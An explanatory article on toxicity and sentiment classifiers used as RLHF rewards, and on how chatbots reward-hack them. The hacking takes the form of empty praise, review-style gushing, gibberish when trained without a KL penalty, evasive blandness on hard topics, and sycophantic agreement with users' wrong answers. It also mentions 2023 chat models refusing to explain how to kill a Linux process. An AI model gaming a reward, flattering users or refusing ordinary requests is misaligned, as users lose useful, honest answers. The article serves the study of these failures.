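# Toxicity and sentiment reward models for chatbots, and how generic positive language exploits them

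## How a toxicity or sentiment classifier becomes a training reward

A classifier reward is a training signal computed from the output of a text classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories. Developers use it in fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a language model behaves as a chatbot. To make a chatbot kind, or at least not abusive, they can run its answers through a classifier that detects toxic language or positive sentiment and train the chatbot to write answers that score better. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the developer's goal. A chatbot can raise the score without serving the goal, which researchers call reward hacking. With these classifiers, an easy way to do so is generic positive language, meaning praise, cheer or reassurance that would fit almost any prompt.

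Training with a classifier reward is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. A developer who uses a classifier reward follows the same procedure but replaces the second model with an existing classifier.

### What the classifiers measure

A sentiment classifier estimates whether a text is positive or negative in tone. Developers usually train it on reviews of products or films, since the reviewer's star rating supplies the label and nobody has to annotate anything. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study of the method, built theirs from Amazon reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The raw output of such a classifier is a number z without upper or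 lower limit, the log-odds or logit, which a last step squeezes into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = log(p / (1 − p))

Developers can use either the classifier's probability or its logit as the reward. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.99 to a logit of about 4.6. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the probability but raises the logit by about 2.3, so a chatbot trained on the logit still gains a good deal from making an obviously cheerful text more cheerful. Ziegler and colleagues used the logit.

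A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. Developers usually train it on online comments that human annotators have labelled. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person's identity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive somebody out of the discussion. The early training comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the newer version was trained on 38 million records in many languages, heavily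 skewed towards English.

Jigsaw presents its toxicity score as the probability that a reader will perceive a comment as toxic. According to its documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that eight people in ten perceive the comment as toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, accept this reading because Jigsaw calibrates the model, adjusting its outputs until about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are in fact toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, explain that a score of 0.7 therefore indicates more certainty than a score of 0.5, but does not measure how severe the abuse is. A mild insult that everybody recognises can outscore a veiled threat that half the readers miss, and a reward based on the score would penalise the insult more.

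In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise even treating the scores as probabilities, because Jigsaw normalises them on a collection in which half the texts are toxic, unlike any real comment section. In such a collection, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. Where only one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of about 7 to 297, a probability of roughly 2%. This correction doesn't change the order of the scores, and training depends more on that order than on the literal meaning of any one score.

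Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas in February, so as of early December 2026 only existing users can call the service. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it can replace the underlying model at any time, as Hartmann and colleagues note. If the scores were used as a reward, a replacement would change the target in the middle of training.

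### One round of training

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses Perspective as a reward in a very simple way, which makes it a useful example of a training round. The prompt is the first half of a sentence from the web. The policy, which is the language model under training (here a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model), continues the sentence token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Perspective then scores the finished text, and the reward is one minus the toxicity score, so a text with a toxicity of 0.02 gets a reward of 0.98. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers more likely if their reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The process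 then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues went through two million prompts and answers this way for each policy. The policy is never shown an example of a good answer during this process, so the score is its only guidance about quality.

The usual algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is how much better the actual outcome is than the expected one. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage. It computes the ratio between each token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Once that ratio exceeds a limit, for instance 1.2, raising the probability further brings no gain. A matching limit, 0.8 in this example, applies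 to tokens that PPO is making less likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes through the cases one by one. Without these limits, one batch of answers could change the policy drastically.

Small steps still add up, however, and over thousands of them a policy can wander a long way from ordinary language. Developers therefore charge for the distance. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trains on this reward:

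R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x,y) is the classifier's score for the answer. R(x,y) is that score minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). The policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). The reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from which training starts, gives the same answer with probability ρ(y|x). The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Since the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference model, the fraction is 1 at first, so its logarithm and the penalty are both zero.

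Suppose the reference model would write a certain cheerful answer once in a million tries, and training has raised the policy's rate to once in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is about 6.9 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69. That is large when the reward is one minus toxicity, which can never exceed 1, but small compared with a rise of 4 or 5 points in a logit reward. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the reward. An answer that the policy writes less often than the reference model would gets a small bonus instead of a penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the whole term is called the KL penalty.

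Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the answers varied and to keep the policy close to the kind of text for which the reward is still valid. In their style experiments, the reward concerned only tone, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They sometimes held β constant and sometimes chose a target distance in nats and let a controller raise or lower β by up to 2% per adjustment to hold the policy there. For a given β, the best possible policy has an exact formula, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with r/β.

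This kind of training does lower toxicity scores. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the highest toxicity score in each set, and averaged these across prompts. Training GPT-2 with one reward per text lowered this average from 0.192 to 0.130, but made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, rose from 9.58 to 11.75. Querying Perspective after every sentence and basing the reward on the change in toxicity that the sentence caused gave better results, with toxicity of 0.081 and perplexity of 9.77. Unlike a single score for the whole text, sentence scores show where the toxicity is. Because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, these results show that the policy learned to score well on Perspective, but they are weaker evidence of what human readers would think of the text.

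### What a developer can score

The detoxification experiment scored the bot's own text. This is the simplest arrangement because machines produce the prompts, answers and scores, so training can run continuously without users.

A developer can also run the classifier on the user's reply, on the assumption that a pleased or friendly reply is evidence of a good answer. Ziegler and colleagues cite 2019 work by Jaques and colleagues that trained dialogue models on such implicit preferences. This signal is appealing because it comes from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. But collecting it requires conversations with them, and their tone also depends on the subject and on the kind of day they have had.

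Or a developer can have people, or another AI, compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best, then train a preference model on these choices. In its standard form, the model gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))). Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between two answers' scores is meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues settled on comparisons after they found that people struggled to grade texts consistently with absolute numbers.

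Human comparisons are expensive. That group used 5,000 of them to teach a model a style of writing and 60,000 to teach it to summarise, and the judgements were still noisy. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time, when random picks would give 25%. For a question-answering task, Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per example for about six minutes of work. Lambert writes that many open research groups could not afford RLHF data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Perspective is free, responds in about a tenth of a second and accepts raw text. A developer can start training the same afternoon without collecting new labels, and the score's name seems to match the goal.

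A developer who uses a ready-made classifier instead of a preference model gives up the connection to the task. The people who supply comparisons for a preference model see the prompt and judge answers that a language model wrote, and the developer can tell them what to value. If the policy changes a lot during training, the developer can collect new comparisons and retrain the preference model, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries. A ready-made classifier learned from other people's reviews or comments and stays as it is. Welbl and colleagues note that Perspective is outside its training domain when it scores a language model's output. Such a classifier also usually receives the answer without the prompt, so "That's wonderful, you should be so proud!" gets the same score whether the user has announced a promotion or a bereavement. A preference model is a proxy too, and its labelers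 take shortcuts, but they would probably notice that the reply doesn't suit a bereavement.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Most detoxification experiments use prompts from a single collection, which Gehman and colleagues published along with a method for measuring toxicity. They took 100,000 sentences from a large corpus of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts have a Perspective score of at least 0.5, the study's threshold for toxicity. To test a language model, researchers have it continue each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation, and score the continuations with Perspective.

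Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. On toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a probability of toxicity of 0.88. On non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.51 and 0.48. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored about the same.

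The probability of toxicity is a strict measure and does not describe a typical answer. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a probability of 0.48 would correspond to about one toxic continuation in 39.

Both measures also depend on the version of Perspective used. Jigsaw updated the model over the years without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers later rescored the collection, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable, and nobody will be able to recompute the old ones after the shutdown.

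Researchers still train on these prompts with classifier rewards, though some now measure toxicity with a separate classifier. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of how individual training examples influence a model, trains a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, using openings of 10 to 15 tokens from the collection as prompts. The reward is a hate-speech classifier's logit for "not hate", and an unrelated classifier measures the toxicity of the results. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses the same two classifiers, tests the model on 500 held-out prompts after every PPO step, and plots separate curves for the reward and the independent toxicity score.

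## Why generic positive text earns a high reward

The KL penalty discourages a policy from drifting away from ordinary language, but the policy can still drift into empty praise if the classifier scores that praise highly enough. A short formula relates the required score to β and to how often the reference model would have given the same answer.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt x, training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

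J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The policy that reaches the maximum is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z, the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every answer, so researchers usually leave it out and write π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to".

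The proof is brief. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β log Z. After substituting this into J, the terms with ρ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π*.

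Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call this solution an exponential tilt of the reference model. They use it as an idealised model of both PPO with a KL penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Real training only approaches the optimum, and Ziegler and colleagues' policies were still well short of it after two million answers.

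Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the exchange rate between them:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = ( ρ(y₁|x) / ρ(y₂|x) ) × e^((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and the proxy reward scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. An answer's usefulness affects its probability only through the reward and the reference model's probabilities.

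### A cancelled flight

Suppose an airline has cancelled a user's flight and the user asks a chatbot what to do. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the reference model has only three possible answers. Answer A explains that no seats are left today, that the next flight leaves at 7:40 tomorrow, and that the user must pay for a hotel and claim the money back. It is specific but sounds negative. Answer B offers to rebook the user on the 7:40 flight and explains the hotel claim in a mild tone. Answer C calls the user an amazing traveller and promises that everything will turn out wonderfully. The first two columns of numbers below are invented for illustration, and the other columns are calculated from them with the formula.

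| Answer | Reference model | Log-odds of "positive" | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 1 with probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific, sounds negative | 60% | −1 | 4% | 30% | 48% |
| B, helpful, mild | 39% | +1 | 20% | 53% | 50% |
| C, empty praise | 1% | +6 | 76% | 17% | 2% |

At β = 1 the weight of C is 0.01 × e^6, or about 4.03. The weight of B is 0.39 × e, about 1.06, and that of A is 0.60 × e^(−1), about 0.22. Dividing each by their sum, 5.32, gives the shares. Training has made C 76 times as common, which incurs a penalty of log 76, about 4.33. Subtracting this from C's reward of 6 leaves 1.67. A and B have become rarer, so their penalty is negative and adds to their reward, which also brings them to 1.67. Since all three are equal, no further change to the policy would increase the average reward minus penalty.

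Doubling β from 1 to 2 helps considerably, because C overtakes B only when β falls below about 1.36. As a constant penalty weakens, B's share rises from 39% under a very strong penalty to a peak of about 53% near β = 2.2, then falls. A developer who only cares whether the user gets usable information would do better not to train at all, because A and B together make up 99% of the reference model's answers, compared with 83% at β = 2 and 24% at β = 1.

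The last column uses the classifier's probability as the reward instead of its log-odds, which makes the three rewards 0.27, 0.73 and 0.998. C still has the highest reward, but its lead over B is too small to make up for C's rarity.

Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the same kind of optimum from a real model's probabilities. Their model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The reward came from a language model instructed to reward agreement with the user, not from a sentiment classifier. Without optimization, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The optimal policy was wrong 37.7% of the time at a penalty equivalent to β = 0.25 in the notation used here. They measured the probabilities and scores, but calculated the optimal policy with the formula instead of training the model.

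An answer like C is also easy to miss beforehand. A developer who reads 100 of the reference model's answers to the flight question has about a 37% chance of never seeing C, and in that case would conclude that the classifier's scores look sensible. In the trivia experiment, the researchers replaced the judge's scores with correct ones for 256 answers drawn from the original model. Nearly all of these answers were correct, so the judge's mistakes about wrong answers remained, and the optimal policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time.

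### Where the high score comes from

In the example, empty praise gets a log-odds of +6 and a helpful answer only +1. We can expect such a gap from a sentiment classifier for several reasons.

A sentiment classifier scores tone and usually doesn't receive the prompt, so C earns its +6 on any subject. Ziegler and colleagues gave their classifier the opening text along with the continuation, but it still estimated only whether the whole passage sounded positive, not whether the continuation suited the opening. Preference models can reward a response for fitting its prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a recent preference model scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a person's race or sex. The scores changed with the prompt, and part of the change was a bonus for responses written for that prompt. (The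 model also scored responses higher under the white and male prompts, so sensitivity to the prompt can introduce bias.) A classifier that never receives the prompt cannot give such a bonus. It seems to follow, though this is an argument rather than a measurement, that training will reinforce stock praise on every prompt, and a good specific answer only on the few prompts it fits.

Words of praise probably account for much of the score. A classifier trained on reviews learns which words are common in five-star reviews. The simplest kind adds up the evidence from each word, so a word that is eight times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the log-odds. Three such words are enough for a score of +6, and an explanation of how to rebook a flight may not contain any. This is only an approximation for larger classifiers, which also respond to word order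 and context.

Researchers have measured similar biases in preference models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks (as in "Sure!"), length and bold type among the features that such models can favour. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues add inflated politeness. To explain these biases, they hypothesise that surface features survive when developers compress a complicated goal into one number, and that a policy can produce those features more easily than it can improve its answers.

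Log-odds have no upper limit, so stronger praise can keep raising the reward. At β = 1, the factor e^r in the formula equals the odds p/(1 − p), so raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer about ten times as common relative to the others. If the reward were the probability itself, the same increase would make the answer less than 1% more common. Whether the log-odds actually keep rising depends on the classifier, which learned from ordinary reviews and may behave oddly on text more gushing than any of them.

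A toxicity reward has a different weakness in that it saturates. When the reward is one minus the toxicity score, a useful and harmless answer might earn 0.98 and an empty one 0.99. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the ratio of empty to useful answers by only 1.1, so the reward barely affects the choice between them. But if a user asks how to recognise an abusive relationship, a frank answer has to describe insults and threats. The classifier might give it a toxicity of 0.30, against 0.02 for a polite change of subject. (These scores are invented too.) The difference of 0.28 multiplies the ratio of evasive to frank answers by about 16, so the reward favours evasion on hard subjects like this one.

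Chat models from 2023 had a similar fault, though it cannot be traced to a toxicity classifier. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert recalls a common test question, how to kill a Linux process (stop a program). Llama 2's chat models and Claude 2.1 were known for refusing such requests because of the word "kill". He warns against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' data guidelines, system prompts and safety filters also played a part.

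An unbounded sentiment reward should therefore push the policy towards exaggeration, while a saturating toxicity reward should push it towards blandness. If a developer instead uses a toxicity classifier's logit, the reward no longer levels off, and the policy can keep raising its reward by producing ever more inoffensive text.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Economists knew the general problem long before chatbots. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. When developers train a model on a proxy, the problem usually appears as over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising during training while the quality they care about rises for a time and then falls. In the flight example, B's share follows this pattern as β decreases.

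Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large preference model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy, either with PPO or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold reward R well:

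R(d) = d (α − b d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d (α − b log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and b are fitted constants (b is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). Both curves rise and then fall. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also worked out how much of the problem random error could explain. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with high proxy scores partly selects for favourable noise. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real, but the gold reward would still keep rising. The observed fall must therefore have another cause, perhaps errors that grow as the text moves away from what the proxy learned from. A sentiment classifier's error also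 varies with the quality of the answer, and in the flight example it is largest for the emptiest one.

In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given distance from the starting model but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty only halted the policy earlier, much as stopping training would. The researchers cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

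### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can be relied on. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

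If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero and its true value does not improve. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1,000 to one in a million of the reference model's answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time adds about 10 to its average reward, yet its KL divergence is less than 0.1 nats, compared with about 3 nats for the flight policy at β = 1. The divergence is small because it is averaged over all the policy's answers, and 99% of them are normal.

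If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open preference models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Because these tests covered preference models, they are only weak evidence about the log-odds of a sentiment classifier. The flight example doesn't depend on heavy tails, though, since C's score of +6 is not extreme.

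For classifier rewards, the more doubtful condition is that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that this condition fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but is large only for answers of ordinary value. Picking the answers with the highest proxy scores then selects ordinary answers with large positive errors, and in the limit their true value is no better than average.

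Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy tails by raising a small preference model's rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger preference model not used in training rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which are related to KL but penalise large ratios between policy and reference model more heavily, prevented the collapse, and the score usually rose and levelled off. The researchers do not claim that ordinary preference models have such tails, and they note that widely used ones often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Still, switching from probability to log-odds also keeps the order of the answers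 while spreading the highest scores further apart.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

An obvious remedy is to limit the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model and used another language model to compare its answers with the starting model's. When they lowered the cap on the reward, the trained model won more comparisons, although its proxy reward fell. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. They recommend subtracting a reference answer's score from the reward, then applying the sigmoid, the function that turns a logit into a probability. The resulting reward rises steeply at first, where optimisation is fairly safe, and levels off towards 1. On one benchmark, this method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than its competitors'. For a sentiment classifier,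 the method amounts to using the probability as the reward instead of the log-odds, apart from the shift by the reference answer's score.

However, a bound doesn't change which answer has the highest reward, and its effect depends on β. With the probability as the reward, C's share in the flight example is 2% at β = 1, but 27% at β = 0.1 and 84% at β = 0.05. Fu and colleagues consider reward hacking unavoidable if training lasts long enough, and think their method helps by giving developers a longer period in which they can safely stop.

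Bounding a reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading program whose rewards are bounded, so it has no incentive to avoid huge losses. This objection seems weak for tone, because users gain little from a tenth superlative in a reply.

### Whether a well-set penalty is enough

There is solid evidence that a KL penalty helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that removing the penalty from PPO on an ordinary preference model lowered the win rate from 40.2% to 7.2% and raised the KL divergence from 9.2 to 192.6. PPO needed no penalty when the preference model was retrained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers.

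Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how strict the limit should be in theory. They consider a policy that may move at most K nats from the reference model, with a reward learned from M comparisons, and prove that the gain in true reward grows at most as √(min{K, log M}), apart from constants. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further brings no real gain and risks over-optimisation, so the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about 6 more nats. In experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the best achievable gold reward closely followed the predicted dependence on M. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a more abstract setting: limiting an AI system's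 capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results, even though its objective is wrong.

One reason not to rely on the KL penalty is that it "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change", as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) puts it in an analysis of training on automatic checks of correctness. A one-nat change towards cheerfulness incurs the same penalty as a one-nat change towards better advice. Some evidence even suggests that a tight limit favours shallow changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and similar methods, found that models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation.

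A strong penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. In simulations from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which also concerns automatic checks, raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 in a case where training already worked well without the penalty. In the flight example, a very strong penalty brings back the reference model's rate of 60% gloomy answers. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the policy can learn. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the KL penalty worked decently, but another method did better, especially when the preference model was weak. That method steers training towards policies whose reward hardly changes when their parameters change slightly.

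The rule of Aouad and colleagues does not provide a budget for classifier rewards. It assumes that people, or a model standing in for them, have compared answers by their true value, so more comparisons give more information about what people want. A million extra product reviews would teach a sentiment classifier more about tone but nothing about cancelled flights. A developer can still find a β that works, as β = 2 does tolerably well in the example, but only by using a measure of quality other than the classifier's score.

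## OpenAI's experiments with a positive-sentiment reward

Ziegler and colleagues measured quality separately from the classifier's score by paying people to compare their models' outputs. They trained one model on a sentiment classifier and another on human choices, then gave both the same task. People clearly preferred the model trained on human choices. The task was simpler than chat, since the models only had to continue a short passage of fiction in a cheerful way.

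### A review classifier in place of people

The OpenAI team wanted to train language models on human judgement. Human judgements are slow and noisy, so the team first tested the method with a reward it could compute exactly, the log-odds of its Amazon review classifier. The researchers called this reward "complex but somewhat artificial".

The passages came from BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in BookCorpus, so the reference model for the KL penalty already tended to produce fiction. In each round of training, the policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and added 24 more, about a sentence or two.

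To find out how many human judgements the method would need, OpenAI's researchers simulated a labeler who always chose the continuation with the higher score from a sentiment classifier. They trained a preference model on these choices, then used that model to train a policy. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy raised the classifier's score nearly as much as a policy trained directly on the classifier.

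### Reward against KL divergence

Since they knew the reward exactly, the researchers could also compare their policies with the best possible ones. They drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^(r/β), following the formula for the optimal policy. They plotted reward against KL divergence for the estimated optimum and for policies trained with PPO, all with a small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

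The reward rose as OpenAI's researchers allowed the policy to move further from the reference model, but they state that this came "at the cost of less natural samples". After two million continuations the policy was still short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. At larger distances the reward kept rising, but estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples. A policy 10 nats away typically writes continuations that the reference model would produce about 22,000 times less often, so almost none of them appear in an ordinary-sized sample from the reference model.

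The curve's vertical axis shows only the classifier's score. Gao and colleagues later added a second score as a stand-in for human judgement and could see where that score began to fall. Ziegler and colleagues had no such score for this experiment and judged naturalness by reading the samples.

OpenAI also trained the policy without the KL penalty and reported the results in an appendix. For three unrelated passages, one of them about a plane that exploded, the policy produced the same continuation: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A second version, trained with an entropy bonus (an extra reward for varied word choice), also wrote gibberish, which included the phrase "Love this ride" for every passage. Both versions reached an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. The classifier was trained on real reviews,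 with no labelled examples of nonsense, so it had not learned to give nonsense a low score.

### Human comparisons against the review classifier

For the main experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and hired labelers through the company Scale AI. The labelers saw a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers asked them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the mood implied by the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

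The researchers trained a preference model on 5,000 of these choices and then used it to train a policy, adjusting β to hold the policy about 10 nats from the reference model. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats means that each token the policy generates is on average about one and a half times as likely as under the reference model. This small change per token multiplies to a factor of about 22,000 over the whole continuation.

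They then compared models in pairs on 1,024 new passages, with each model writing two continuations per passage. Three labelers picked the best of the four continuations, and the majority decided which model won. The policy trained on human choices won on 88% of passages against the original GPT-2 and on 77% against the policy trained on the review classifier. A policy trained on 20,000 human choices did about as well as the one trained on 5,000.

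The appendix contains samples for three randomly chosen passages, with three continuations from each model. The table gives one continuation, or part of one, for each passage.

| Passage | GPT-2 before this training | Trained on the review classifier | Trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man talks about a local politician | "He was one of the first teachers to lead by example." | "I love that story. You should read it again." | "He was a good man, with a great smile" |
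| Frightened people arrive at a police station | "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" | "He looked up at the three with a friendly smile." | "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling" |
| A tense meeting with a man called Gunnar | "I will not fight." | "I love this. I love this whole room." | "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." |

Some of the continuations in the third column read like customer reviews. People in a tense scene rarely say that they love the whole room, but hotel guests often write it. We should expect this from the training data, since the classifier learned to recognise favourable opinions in product reviews. The labelers were looking for happy characters and happy events, which a novelist can describe without expressing an opinion.

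The policy trained on human choices also repeated itself. Somebody smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of its nine continuations, compared with two of the nine from the review-classifier policy and none from the original GPT-2. In one, a constable's eyes twinkle as he listens to terrified people at the police station. The reward learned from people therefore also produced generic positive language, though in a style that suits novels better. It is hard to call this reward hacking, because the instructions asked for happy continuations and didn't ask whether they made a good story. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty for story quality.

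### What the 77% can support

The result is good evidence that a review classifier is a poor substitute for human judgments when the goal is happy fiction, but weaker evidence about why. The two reward models differed in size as well as training data. The review classifier had 6 layers, while the researchers built the preference model from GPT-2 itself, which had 36 layers and was already pretrained on a large amount of text. A larger classifier trained on the same reviews might have scored fiction more sensibly. The researchers also did not report how the review-classifier policy compared with the original GPT-2, so the 77% doesn't show whether training with the classifier improved on the original model.

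With 1,024 passages, sampling error would move the figure by only two or three percentage points. The researchers left out error bars because they expected results to vary more between training runs, and they had no estimate of that variation. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, later tried to reproduce the style experiments from OpenAI's released code. Its goal was to match the learning curves, which record the reward during training, so this is evidence about whether the training procedure works, not whether people like the results.

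A more serious problem is that the judges came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained one of the two policies. If those workers had an unusual preference, only the policy trained on their choices would have learned it. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous" because it can show that a policy fits the labelers' choices but not that those choices capture what the researchers care about.

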